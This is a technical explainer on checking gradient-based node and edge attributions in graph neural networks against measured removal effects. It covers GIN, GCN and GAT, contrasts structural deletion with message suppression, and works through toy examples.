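# Checking gradient-based attributions in graph neural networks by removing one node or edge at a time

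## Graph models, attribution scores and removal tests

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Researchers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges, and to work with social networks, product recommendations and computer programs. When a GNN classifies a molecule as toxic, a chemist may want to know which atoms or bonds the classification depended on. Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives of the model's output to give every node or edge a score, with little computation. One way to check whether the scores are right is to remove a node or an edge, run the model again and record how much the output changes.

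Cora, a dataset used throughout this literature, is a citation graph of 2,708 machine-learning papers. Each paper is a node, each of the 5,429 citation links is an edge, and each node has a feature vector with 1,433 entries that record which keywords occur in the paper. Every paper belongs to one of seven classes, which *Graph Signal Processing* (2020) lists as case based, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. The task, called node classification, is to predict a paper's class from its own keywords and from the papers linked to it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on only 20 labelled papers per class. They treated citations as undirected edges, so the model does not use the direction of a citation.

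In graph classification, the model predicts one label for a whole graph. Each graph in the Mutagenicity dataset is a molecule, and the model predicts whether it causes genetic mutations. *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (2024) shows how important each atom was to a trained model in two of these molecules. In one, the carbon atoms, some of which form a ring, mattered most. In the other, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms (NO₂) stood out. Both structures are known for their mutagenic effects. Below, a "case" is a single prediction to be explained, whether for one paper in Cora or for one molecule.

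### One message-passing layer

A GNN starts from the feature vectors and updates them in successive layers. In each layer every node receives a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up (or combines them in some other way that ignores their order) and computes a new vector from the total and its own old vector. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the layer in a form that suits the study of removal, because it separates each message from the coefficient that scales it. With summation as the way of combining messages, it reads

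$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \to v} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ layers, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector. The function $\psi$ produces the message from node $u$ to node $v$, the number $c_{uv}$ scales it, and $\phi$ computes the new vector. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. The sum runs over the arcs that lead into $v$. An arc is one direction of an edge, and an undirected edge counts as two arcs because messages pass along it both ways. After $k$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ steps of it.

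Three architectures come up often, and the main difference between them that matters here is the coefficient $c_{uv}$. A toy citation graph of four papers illustrates this difference. Paper A has links to B and C, and C also has a link to D. Each paper has a single feature, which is 1 if the paper contains the word "neural" and 0 otherwise. Only B and C contain the word. The message is the sender's feature.

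The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) uses a plain sum, with every coefficient equal to 1, so A receives 1 + 1 = 2. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, define its update as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(k)}\big)\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big),$$

where MLP stands for a multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $\epsilon$ sets how much the node's own vector counts. They chose the sum because other ways of combining messages lose information. A paper with one "neural" neighbour and a paper with two such neighbours have the same mean and the same maximum, but different sums.

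In the Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, the coefficient depends on degree, the number of edges at a node:

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}.$$

The tilde means that each degree includes a connection from the node to itself, so A and C have degree 3 and B has degree 2. B's message arrives at A with weight 0.408 and C's with weight 0.333, for a total of 0.742. C's weight is lower than B's only because C also links to D. The link between C and D therefore affects what A receives, although D's own feature cannot reach A in one layer.

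Graph attention networks (GAT) learn the coefficients from the node vectors. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) compute a score for each arc and then apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The softmax covers the receiving node and all its neighbours. If the weights were 0.2 for A's own vector, 0.5 for B's and 0.3 for C's, A would receive 0.8. In practice, a layer runs several of these attention computations in parallel and concatenates or averages their results.

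The original scoring rule has a weakness, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, identified and repaired in a variant called GATv2. Written for a sender $u$ and a receiver $v$, the two rules are

$$\text{GAT: } e_{uv} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_v \,\|\, W h_u]\big), \qquad \text{GATv2: } e_{uv} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_v \,\|\, h_u]\big).$$

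The vector $a$ and the matrix $W$ hold learned weights, the double bar joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. GAT has no nonlinearity between $W$ and $a$, so together they form a single linear map. As a result, GAT ranks a set of senders in the same order for every receiver. GATv2 puts the nonlinearity between them, so the ranking can vary by receiver. Brody and colleagues tested this on a lookup task in which each query node must find the one key node with a matching attribute. GAT with a single attention computation failed to fit even the training data, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy with as many as 100 keys.

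### From node vectors to a prediction

For node classification, the last layer gives each node one number per class, the logit. A softmax over the logits yields class probabilities. Kipf and Welling's two-layer model for Cora fits on one line:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

The matrix $\hat A$ holds the coefficients $c_{uv}$, $X$ holds the features, the two matrices $W$ hold the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Graph classification also needs pooling (or readout), which merges the vectors of all nodes into one vector for the graph, for example by adding them. A final classifier turns that vector into logits. Xu and colleagues built GIN to pool after every layer and join the results, because earlier layers sometimes generalize better.

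To measure a change in the output, one must choose an output functional, which is the number to read from the model. Di Mauro and colleagues mainly use the logit of the target class, and they also report that class's probability and its margin over the other classes. The choice matters because a removal that lowered all seven Cora logits by 1 would lower the target logit but leave the probability unchanged. They also fix the target class as the one the model predicts on the intact graph, and keep it even when a removal changes the prediction. Otherwise, they could end up comparing the logit for "neural networks" before the removal with the logit for "theory" after it.

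### Attribution scores and removal effects

An attribution score is a number assigned to a node or an edge for its contribution to one prediction. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) study edge scores in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*. As is usual, they explain each case separately after training, with the weights fixed. Their basic gradient score for an edge is the derivative of the output with respect to a multiplier on that edge, which equals 1 in the intact graph.

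The removal effect is a difference between two runs of the model. For an edge $e$ and a prediction at node $v$ in graph $G$, He and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Occ}_v(e) = \Phi(v; G) - \Phi(v; G \setminus e),$$

where $\Phi$ is the output and $G \setminus e$ is the graph without the edge. They call it occlusion; "leave-one-out ablation" is another name for the same thing. A positive effect means that the output drops when the edge goes, so the edge was supporting the prediction. A negative effect means that the edge was holding the output down.

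In the toy graph, the output is the total that A receives in one layer. With GIN, removing the edge between A and B lowers the output from 2 to 1, an effect of 1, and removing the edge between C and D has no effect. With GCN and degrees recounted after the removal, removing the edge between C and D raises the output from 0.742 to 0.816, an effect of about −0.07. The same removal has different effects in the two models because the effect depends on how each model computes its output.

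The same procedure works for nodes, except that removing a node also removes all its edges. In *From Priors to Predictions*, Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025) applied it to GNNs that they had trained on visual reasoning puzzles. They removed one node, recomputed the output and measured how much it changed, to find the parts of the graph that the solution depended on.

Removing edges measures their effect more directly, so the advantage of gradients is that they need less computation. Removing each of a graph's $N$ edges in turn takes $N$ additional forward passes, while a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all edges by applying the chain rule from the output back through the layers. The difference hardly matters for one small molecule, but it adds up in a systematic study. Di Mauro and colleagues worked with 22 combinations of dataset and architecture, 40 trained models for each and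 up to 50 test graphs per model, or as many as 44,000 cases. If each graph had 30 edges, removing them one by one would take about 1.3 million forward passes, compared with 44,000 backward passes for the gradients.

Research on language models involves the same trade-off on a larger scale, with internal components of the network in place of edges. *AtP* (2024) describes a method that scores all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, where exact measurement could require billions of separate interventions. The scores are less accurate because a derivative gives the slope of the output at the intact graph (or the unmodified network), while a removal is a full step away from it. The estimate can therefore differ from the measured effect wherever the output curves in between. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early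 language model, four components accounted for 80% of the error in the gradient estimates. Whether errors in GNNs are concentrated in the same way has to be tested, but the example is a reason to measure at least some removals exactly before trusting the gradient scores.

### What "ground truth" means

In such a check, the removal effect serves as the ground truth for the gradient score. Ground truth here means only the measured response of one trained model to one intervention. This response is exact apart from rounding, but it can change with the trained weights, the output functional or the method of removal.

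A removal effect measures how much a model's output depends on a node or edge, which may differ from the true cause in the world. Suppose that a model classifies a molecule with an NO₂ group as mutagenic, and that removing the nitrogen atom barely changes the logit. This shows that the model's output for this molecule depended little on that atom while everything else stayed in place, but it does not show how NO₂ groups affect mutagenicity. In some datasets, even the labels are approximate. Gilmer and colleagues predicted 13 properties of small organic molecules using labels from an approximate quantum-mechanical simulation, and they point out that no dataset with the experimentally true values exists for these molecules. A removal effect in their model would describe the model's approximation of that simulation.

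Papers on synthetic benchmarks often use "ground truth" to mean a motif planted by the dataset's author, but this report does not use the term that way. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish plausibility, which is whether an explanation recovers an annotated structure, from fidelity, which is how the model's output changes after a deletion.

"Leave-one-out" can also mean dropping one training example, retraining the model and comparing the new model with the old one. Retraining for every example takes a lot of computation even on moderately sized graphs, as *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) notes, so researchers rely on a separate gradient-based shortcut, the influence function. It uses the gradient of the loss on an example and the curvature of the training loss to estimate the effect of dropping that example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box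 Predictions via Influence Functions*, found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, later applied the method to a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. The method's mathematics assumes a strictly convex training loss, roughly one with a single lowest point, and *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) stresses that many deep-learning models do not satisfy this.

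The two meanings are easy to confuse on graphs, because in Cora the same graph serves for training and for prediction. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) also removes single nodes and edges, but it studies how the model's parameters would have turned out without the missing element, and what it calls ground truth comes from retraining. A removal effect, as used here, keeps the parameters fixed and changes only the graph given to the trained model. An edge could have a large effect of one kind and almost none of the other, so the close match that Koh and Liang found on digits is not evidence that edge gradients predict removal effects.

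## What removing a node or an edge does to the model

To check the attribution scores for one prediction, a researcher needs to measure the effect of removing each node or each edge individually, using the same procedure every time. "Removing" can refer to several different operations on the model, and the choice between them can change the size of an effect and even its sign.

### The exhaustive procedure and its cost

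The procedure takes one case and a trained model whose weights stay fixed:

1. Run the model on the intact graph. Note the class it predicts and keep that class as the target throughout.
2. Record the output functional for the target class, for example its logit.
3. Remove one element (a node or an edge).
4. Run the model again and record the same functional for the same class.
5. Subtract the new value from the value on the intact graph. The difference is the removal effect of that element.
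6. Restore the element and go back to step 3 with the next one.

Step 6 ensures that every effect is measured relative to the intact graph. Without it, the tenth difference would measure the effect of removing an edge from a graph that had already lost nine. The model must also give the same output for the same graph each time, so dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, must be disabled.

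A case with $N$ elements takes $N + 1$ forward passes, one of them on the intact graph. Do and colleagues run the model ten times by default for each edge they remove and average the results, but in a model with no random components all ten runs give the same number. In one of their visual puzzles, the rule is to rotate a repeated pattern and colour it red, and the graph connects every pair of tiles. With 100 tiles, such a puzzle would have 4,950 edges and need 4,951 passes, or 49,501 with ten runs per edge. The long diagonal edges mattered most in this puzzle, which fits a rule based on rotation. In a model that reproduced a common human mistake, mirroring the pattern instead of rotating it, short horizontal edges mattered most.

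In node classification, most of the graph is too far from the target node to affect its prediction. He and colleagues call the relevant part the target node's computation graph. In a model with $L$ layers, a message can affect the target only if it arrives at a node within $L - 1$ steps of it, because the message has at most $L - 1$ layers left to travel. The average paper in Cora has about four links. If a paper and its neighbours each had exactly four links, with no loops, only 16 edges could carry a message that reaches the paper in a two-layer model. Testing them would take 17 passes, compared with 5,430 for all the edges in Cora. A paper near a heavily cited one has many more edges to test.

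GCNs need a slightly wider boundary if the degrees change with each removal, because an edge just outside the computation graph can still alter a coefficient inside it, as the link between C and D did in the toy citation graph. The edges to test are then those with at least one end within $L$ steps of the target, 52 in the example above. The dependence on degrees can also cause an error when a researcher cuts out the neighbourhood to reduce the computation in each pass. Nodes at the rim lose some of their links in the cut, so their degrees and the model's output are wrong before any removal. Keeping the original degrees for the intact run, or including one more ring of nodes, prevents this. The extra ring is safer because the degrees then also update correctly after a removal.

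In graph classification, pooling combines the vectors of all nodes, so any node or edge can affect the output. In *Visualization for Histopathology Images using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sureka, Patil and colleagues (2020) turned microscope images of tumours into graphs, with cell nuclei as nodes and edges between nuclei less than 100 pixels apart. Their breast cancer images had 1,546 nuclei on average. Removing them one by one takes 1,547 passes for an average image and about 155,000 for a hundred images.

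### Removing a node

A node supplies its own features, passes on information from its neighbours and, in graph classification, adds its final vector to the pool. Different ways of removing a node stop different contributions. For example, suppose a chain of three nodes, P, Q and R, has the values 1, 2 and 4, and in each of two layers every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. The table shows how different ways of removing Q change the output at P and the sum over all nodes.

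| What happens to Q | Output at P | Effect at P | Sum over nodes | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact graph) | 10 | | 39 | |
| Features set to zero | 6 | 4 | 25 | 14 |
| Edges deleted, node stays in the pool | 1 | 9 | 7 | 32 |
| Edges deleted, node leaves the pool | 1 | 9 | 5 | 34 |

Setting Q's features to zero removes only what Q contributed. Q still receives R's value in the first layer and passes it to P in the second. Deleting Q's edges also cuts R off from P, so the effect at P rises from 4 to 9. Keeping Q in the pool doesn't affect P, but it changes the sum, because an isolated Q still adds its own value of 2. If the model pooled by averaging, it would also divide by three nodes with Q in the pool and by two without it.

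Zeroing a node's features is also a problem because zero is often a meaningful value. In Cora, a paper whose features are all zero contains none of the keywords, and this may shift the model's prediction toward some class. If a layer adds a learned constant to each message, the node also still sends a nonzero message. Zeroing features is therefore suitable for measuring the effect of a node's content, but deleting the node is better for measuring the effect of its presence.

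In recent work, researchers mostly delete a node together with its edges. After each deletion, Do and colleagues compare the outputs of only the remaining nodes, since the removed node no longer has an output. They used this method on a puzzle in which the solver must colour black areas yellow if a green border encloses them. The model depended heavily on the enclosed black nodes when it solved the puzzle, but when it made the common human error of leaving part of an enclosed area black, the nodes in that part had low scores.

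For molecules, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies that removing an atom also removes its bonds and its entry in the pool, which corresponds to the last row of the table. The protocol removes the highest-ranked atoms as a group and, separately, all the other atoms as a group, so it does not measure the effect of removing each atom individually.

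Sureka and colleagues instead removed each nucleus together with all its direct neighbours and those neighbours' edges, to get a more discernible drop. In a graph of 1,546 nodes, the effect of removing one nucleus may be hard to see. They also tried removing everything within two or three steps, and report similar results. The method highlighted features that pathologists also look for: nuclei on the outer layer of the gland in images of in-situ breast cancer, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue, and nearly all nuclei in images of invasive cancer.

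Removing a cluster causes a larger drop, but the score is less precise because it belongs to the whole cluster. An unimportant nucleus next to an important one receives a high score because both are removed together. Clusters around neighbouring nuclei also overlap, so the map looks smoother than a map of single-nucleus effects would. A gradient score for one nucleus could therefore differ from the map even if it perfectly matched the effect of removing that nucleus alone.

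### Two ways to remove an edge

An edge carries a message, and in many models it also affects the coefficients on other messages, for example by raising a node's degree. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore distinguish two interventions. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, including degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and leaves the degrees and attention weights unchanged.

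The difference appears even in a single node that averages three neighbours' values. If the values are 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2.

| Neighbour whose edge is removed | Average after structural deletion | Effect | Average after message suppression | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 | 0.5 | (0 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 | 0 | (3 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 | −0.5 | (3 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 5/3 | 1/3 |

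For the neighbour with value 1, even the sign differs. Deleting its edge raises the average, because 1 is below the average of the others. Suppressing its message lowers the average, because a 0 takes the place of the 1 while the node still divides by three. In general, with $n$ neighbours of average value $m$, the effect of removing a neighbour with value $x$ is

$$\frac{x - m}{n - 1}\ \text{ under structural deletion}, \qquad \frac{x}{n}\ \text{ under message suppression}.$$

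Structural deletion therefore measures how far a neighbour's value lies from the average, while message suppression measures how much the neighbour contributes to that average. The suppression effects add up to the whole output of 2, and the deletion effects add up to zero. Both interventions rank the neighbours in the same order by signed effect here, but their rankings by absolute size differ. Under structural deletion, the neighbours with values 3 and 1 tie for first place and the neighbour with value 2 comes last.

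Removing the link between A and B in the toy citation graph shows the same contrast in the architectures of the previous section. With GIN, the effect is 1 under both interventions. With GCN, A's total falls from 0.742 to 0.408 under structural deletion, because A's degree drops and C's message gains weight, and to 0.333 under message suppression. In the GAT example, the softmax after structural deletion divides the full weight between A and C. C's weight doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and A receives 0.6 instead of 0.8, an effect of 0.2. After message suppression, C's weight stays at 0.3 and A receives 0.3, an effect of 0.5.

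The link between C and D had a small negative effect in the GCN under structural deletion. Its effect is exactly zero under message suppression, because no message on that link can reach A in one layer.

### Replacing a message with an average

Instead of zero, a researcher could replace a message with an average, such as the mean message over many graphs, so that the layer receives something typical. In the averaging example, replacing each neighbour in turn with the value 2 gives effects of 1/3, 0 and −1/3, which have the same signs as the effects of structural deletion but are two thirds the size. In a layer that averages, replacing a message with the mean of the remaining messages has exactly the same effect as deleting the edge. For example, replacing the 3 with 1.5 gives (1.5 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.5, which is also the mean of the remaining 2 and 1.

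The drawback is that an average depends on which inputs are averaged. The mean over all molecules in a dataset differs from the mean over the mutagenic ones, so the two give different effects. An average can also be unlike any real input, as in Cora, where the mean of the keyword features is a vector of small fractions that describes no actual paper.

A related option is to change the edge's weight, as in EiG-Search, a method that He and colleagues discuss. It moves the weight from its usual value to a chosen baseline and divides the change in output by the change in weight. The baseline is usually zero, and He and colleagues prove that the score then equals the ordinary removal effect for a single edge in an unweighted graph. With a baseline of 0.5, the score for such an edge would be twice the effect of halving its weight. Di Mauro and colleagues suppress messages by setting them to zero,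 so their results below do not extend to averages.

### When the two interventions give the same result

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give identical outputs if every layer of the model meets two conditions:

- **Zero absorption.** Adding messages of zero never changes the result of combining the messages. A sum has this property. A mean does not, because each zero increases the number it divides by.
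- **Edge-set-free coefficients.** Removing edges does not change the coefficient on any edge that remains. GIN meets this condition. GCN, with its degree-based coefficients, and attention models, with their softmax over the neighbours, do not.

The final prediction must also depend only on the last layer's node vectors. The paper's Proposition 1 then holds for every graph, every setting of the weights and every set of removed edges.

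The proof goes layer by layer. Neither intervention changes the node features, so both runs start the first layer with the same vectors, and every remaining edge carries the same message in both. Each remaining edge also has the same coefficient in both runs, because coefficients do not depend on the edge set. The removed edges are missing in one run and contribute zeros in the other, and zeros do not change the combined message. Both runs therefore leave the first layer with the same vectors, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

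The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Di Mauro and colleagues construct a layer that violates both and still gives equal results. It multiplies each message by the number of incoming edges and then averages the messages, so the two dependences cancel and a plain sum remains. None of the architectures they tested works this way.

When a model combines messages by summing them, Proposition 2 gives the exact gap between the interventions at the first layer. If $U$ is the set of removed arcs and $E \setminus U$ the set of arcs that remain, then the total at node $v$ under structural deletion minus the total under message suppression is

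$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u, x_v).$$

Each term is a message on a remaining arc, multiplied by the change in its coefficient. The removed arcs do not appear, since they add nothing under either intervention. The formula covers the averaging example, where each coefficient is 1/3. Deleting the edge from the neighbour with value 3 raises the other two coefficients to 1/2, so the gap is (1/2 − 1/3) × (2 + 1) = 0.5, which is the difference between 1.5 and 1 in the table. For a node with $n$ neighbours, this gap is the average of the remaining values divided by $n$. It shrinks as the neighbourhood grows, but so do the effects, so the distinction can matter just as much for a node with a hundred neighbours.

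Large changes in the coefficients can produce a small gap, because the terms can cancel. Di Mauro and colleagues give an example in which two coefficients each change by 2 on messages of 1 and −1, and the gap is zero. If a single coefficient changes by 1 on a message of 1, the gap is 1. The formula applies only to the first layer, because from the second layer on, the two runs start from different node vectors and the messages also differ.

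To see whether the violations have visible consequences, Di Mauro and colleagues used a small irregular graph and models with random, untrained weights. They applied both interventions to every possible set of removed edges and recorded the largest difference between the resulting logits. The comparison includes GraphSAGE, which combines a node's own vector with a sum or mean of its neighbours' vectors.

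| Model | Zero absorption | Edge-set-free coefficients | Largest logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN (sum) | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE (sum) | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE (mean) | no | yes | 0.410 |

Comparing the two versions of GraphSAGE shows most clearly where a gap comes from, because replacing the sum with a mean was enough to create one. The zeros for GIN and summing GraphSAGE follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the code implements both interventions correctly. The other three numbers are the worst cases for one small graph, and many of the sets contain several edges. The interventions can therefore diverge, but these numbers don't estimate the typical gap for a single edge in a trained model. They also give no reason to think that GATv2 is generally more sensitive than GCN to the choice of intervention.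 Di Mauro and colleagues then studied trained models, and GIN again showed no gap beyond rounding error.

For a GIN that sums its messages, a researcher can use whichever intervention is easier to program. For other models, the choice depends on the question. A chemist who wants to know how the prediction depends on a bond being there needs structural deletion, which counts the change in node degrees as part of the bond's effect. Someone who wants to trace which messages carried information to the output needs message suppression, which holds the degrees fixed. Either intervention can put the model in a state that did not occur in training. The software can also determine which intervention is used without the user noticing. In PyTorch Geometric, a library for building GNNs, the edge mask used by a popular explanation method multiplies messages after the model has computed its degree coefficients,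 so setting an edge's mask to zero only suppresses its message. Structural deletion requires dropping the edge from the input.

### One arc or both

An undirected edge consists of two arcs, and a program can remove one or both. Di Mauro and colleagues remove single arcs in their main analysis and repeat it with bonds, which combine both arcs. Using arcs roughly doubles the number of forward passes. It also makes it possible to stop P from receiving messages from Q while Q still receives messages from P. A chemical bond can't be removed in only one direction, so for molecules the effect of removing a single arc describes the model's computation and not a possible change to the molecule.

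The effects of removing an edge's two arcs separately do not generally add up to the effect of removing the whole edge. In the chain P, Q, R, removing the arc from Q to P lowers the output at P from 10 to 1, an effect of 9. Removing only the arc from P to Q lowers the output from 10 to 9, an effect of 1, because P's value can no longer travel to Q in the first layer and back in the second. Removing both arcs has an effect of 9, not 10, because without the arc from Q to P, nothing that P sends to Q can return.

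A researcher who wants the effect of an undirected edge therefore has to remove both arcs in the same run. When Guo and colleagues test how well models withstand missing edges, they drop both directions together to keep the graph symmetric, and leave self-loops (connections from a node to itself) in place. Removing single arcs makes more sense when direction has a meaning, or when the aim is to follow information through the layers. The attribution scores must cover the same unit as the removal, since the score for one arc need not match the effect of removing two.

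### Which output to read

Studies also differ in the output they record. Sureka and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use the probability of a class instead of its logit. The margin, which Di Mauro and colleagues also report, compares the logit $z_c$ of the target class with the logits of all other classes:

$$m_c = z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}.$$

Removing a node or an edge can change the target logit and the margin in opposite directions. Suppose a model with two classes gives logits of 4 for the target class, "mutagenic", and 1 for "not mutagenic", and that removing a bond changes them to 5 and 4. The target logit rises by 1, which suggests that the bond was counting against the prediction. But the margin falls from 3 to 1 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, which suggests that the bond was supporting it. The measures differ because the logit reflects the evidence for one class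 alone, while the margin and the probability compare that class with the others.

The probability equals $1/(1 + e^{-m_c})$, so it increases with the margin $m_c$. Within one case, the two therefore rank the signed effects of single removals in the same order, but the sizes of the effects can differ greatly. A drop in the margin from 5 to 3 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.953, while a drop from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. Probability is a poor scale for comparing edges from different cases, because when the model is very confident, even edges that strongly influence the margin have little effect on the probability.

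Do and colleagues take the mean squared difference between the outputs with and without the element, which captures changes anywhere in the output rather than in a single class. This measure is never negative, so it cannot distinguish an edge that supports the prediction from one that opposes it, and the natural comparison is with the absolute value of a gradient score. For edges, they also rescale the results so that the smallest effect in each graph becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This keeps the order of the edges, but the top edge scores 1 even in a graph where no single removal changes the output much.

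Whichever functional a study uses, the removal effects apply to the class it chose as the target. If the model wrongly classifies a harmless molecule as mutagenic, the effects for "mutagenic" show which bonds the mistake depended on. Finding what supported the correct class can require calculating the effects separately for that class, which needs no more forward passes if the researcher saved all the logits from each run.

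## How gradients give scores to nodes and edges

To compare the derivatives from a backward pass with removal effects, a researcher has to turn the derivatives into one score per node or edge. Several methods do this, and their scores can differ in size and even in sign.

### Scores for nodes

Let $y$ be the output, for example the target logit, and let $x_n$ be the feature vector of node $n$. The gradient $\partial y/\partial x_n$ has one entry per feature, so each paper in Cora gets 1,433 numbers. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly. Three common ways to reduce the vector to one number are

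$$\text{norm: } \Big\|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_n}\Big\|, \qquad \text{signed sum: } \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{nj}}, \qquad \text{gradient times input: } \sum_j x_{nj}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{nj}}.$$

The norm is the length of the gradient vector. The table shows all three for two nodes with the same features and opposite gradients, in a model whose output is linear in the features.

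| | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (−3, 4) |
| Norm | 5 | 5 |
| Signed sum | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −2 |
| Effect of setting the features to zero | 2 | −2 |

Both nodes have a norm of 5, although node 1 supports the prediction and node 2 opposes it. The norm has no sign, so it can match only the absolute size of a removal effect. The signed sum has the wrong sign for both nodes here. It describes the effect of raising every feature by the same small amount, while a removal changes each feature from its own value to zero. Gradient times input accounts for this by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value.

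*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) replaces the negative entries of the gradient with zero before taking the norm, to keep only what contributes positively to the class. This gives node 1 a score of 3 and node 2 a score of 4, so node 2 ranks first even though it lowers the output. A positive derivative means that increasing a feature would raise the output, but it doesn't show whether the features already present support that output.

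Pope and colleagues also adapt Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition that resembles gradient times input but uses the node vectors of a later layer. For each entry in these vectors, it averages the derivative over all nodes. A node's score is the sum of its own entries multiplied by these averages, with negative sums set to zero. In a molecule, an atom's vector after three layers also contains information from atoms up to three bonds away, so a high score can reflect the atom's surroundings more than the atom itself.

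For a paper in Cora, gradient times input adds up the derivatives for the keywords that the paper contains, because its other features are zero. The norm and the signed sum also include the derivatives for the absent keywords. But even gradient times input only estimates the effect of zeroing a node's features. In the chain P, Q, R from the previous section, Q's value is 2 and the derivative of the output at P with respect to it is also 2, so Q's score is 4. Zeroing Q's value has an effect of exactly 4, but deleting Q's edges has an effect of 9, so a score for a node's presence has to involve its edges.

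### Gates on edges

A citation link in Cora has no features of its own, so its score comes from the multiplier introduced earlier, here called a gate $g_e$, which is 1 when the edge is present and 0 when it is absent. The derivative with respect to the gate on the intact graph is the edge gradient:

$$\mathrm{Grad}(e) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial g_e}\Big|_{g = 1}.$$

Removing the edge changes its gate from 1 to 0, so the edge gradient estimates the effect of removal, with the same sign convention. Gradient times input gives the same number because the input is 1.

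In the chain, let $a$ be the gate on the edge between P and Q and $b$ the gate on the edge between Q and R. After the first layer, P has the value $1 + 2a$ and Q has the value $2 + a + 4b$. The second layer adds $a$ times Q's value to P's, so the output at P is

$$y = 1 + 4a + a^2 + 4ab.$$

With both gates at 1, the output is 10, as before. The edge gradients are $4 + 2a + 4b = 10$ for P–Q and $4a = 4$ for Q–R, while the removal effects are 9 and 4. The gradient overestimates the effect of removing P–Q because of the term $a^2$, which comes from P's value passing to Q and back across the same edge. As He and colleagues point out, even a linear model can depend nonlinearly on its edge weights.

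### One gate for all layers or one per layer

In the example, both layers share the gate $a$. A researcher can instead give each edge a separate gate in each layer. The output then becomes

$$y = 1 + 2a_1 + a_2\,(2 + a_1 + 4b_1),$$

where the subscripts number the layers. The gradients are 3 for $a_1$, 7 for $a_2$ and 4 for $b_1$. The gate $b_2$ has a gradient of zero, because a message between Q and R in the last layer arrives too late to reach P. By the chain rule, the two gradients for P–Q add up to 10, the gradient of the shared gate.

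The squared term has disappeared, so closing any one of these gates changes the output by exactly its gradient. He and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in general. However, closing one gate blocks an edge in one layer and leaves it open in the others, which no change to the input graph can do. Separate gates help trace the path that information took through the network, but checking scores against the removal of a citation or a bond requires using the same gate for an edge in every layer.

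### Before or after normalisation

In a GCN the gate can multiply the finished message, or it can enter the graph earlier and also change the degrees. For an arc from $u$ to $v$, the two options give the coefficients

$$\text{after: } \frac{g_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}, \qquad \text{before: } \frac{g_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u(g)\,\tilde d_v(g)}} \quad\text{with}\quad \tilde d_v(g) = 1 + \sum_w g_{wv}.$$

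GATv2 offers the same choice around its softmax. A gate after the softmax multiplies the attention weight $\alpha_{uv}$. A gate before it can multiply the exponential of each score $s_{uv}$, so that closing one gate raises the other weights:

$$\text{after: } g_{uv}\,\alpha_{uv}, \qquad \text{before: } \frac{g_{uv}\exp(s_{uv})}{\sum_w g_{wv}\exp(s_{wv})}.$$

The sum includes the node itself, with a gate fixed at 1. Multiplying the score by the gate would not remove an edge, because a score of zero still produces a positive attention weight.

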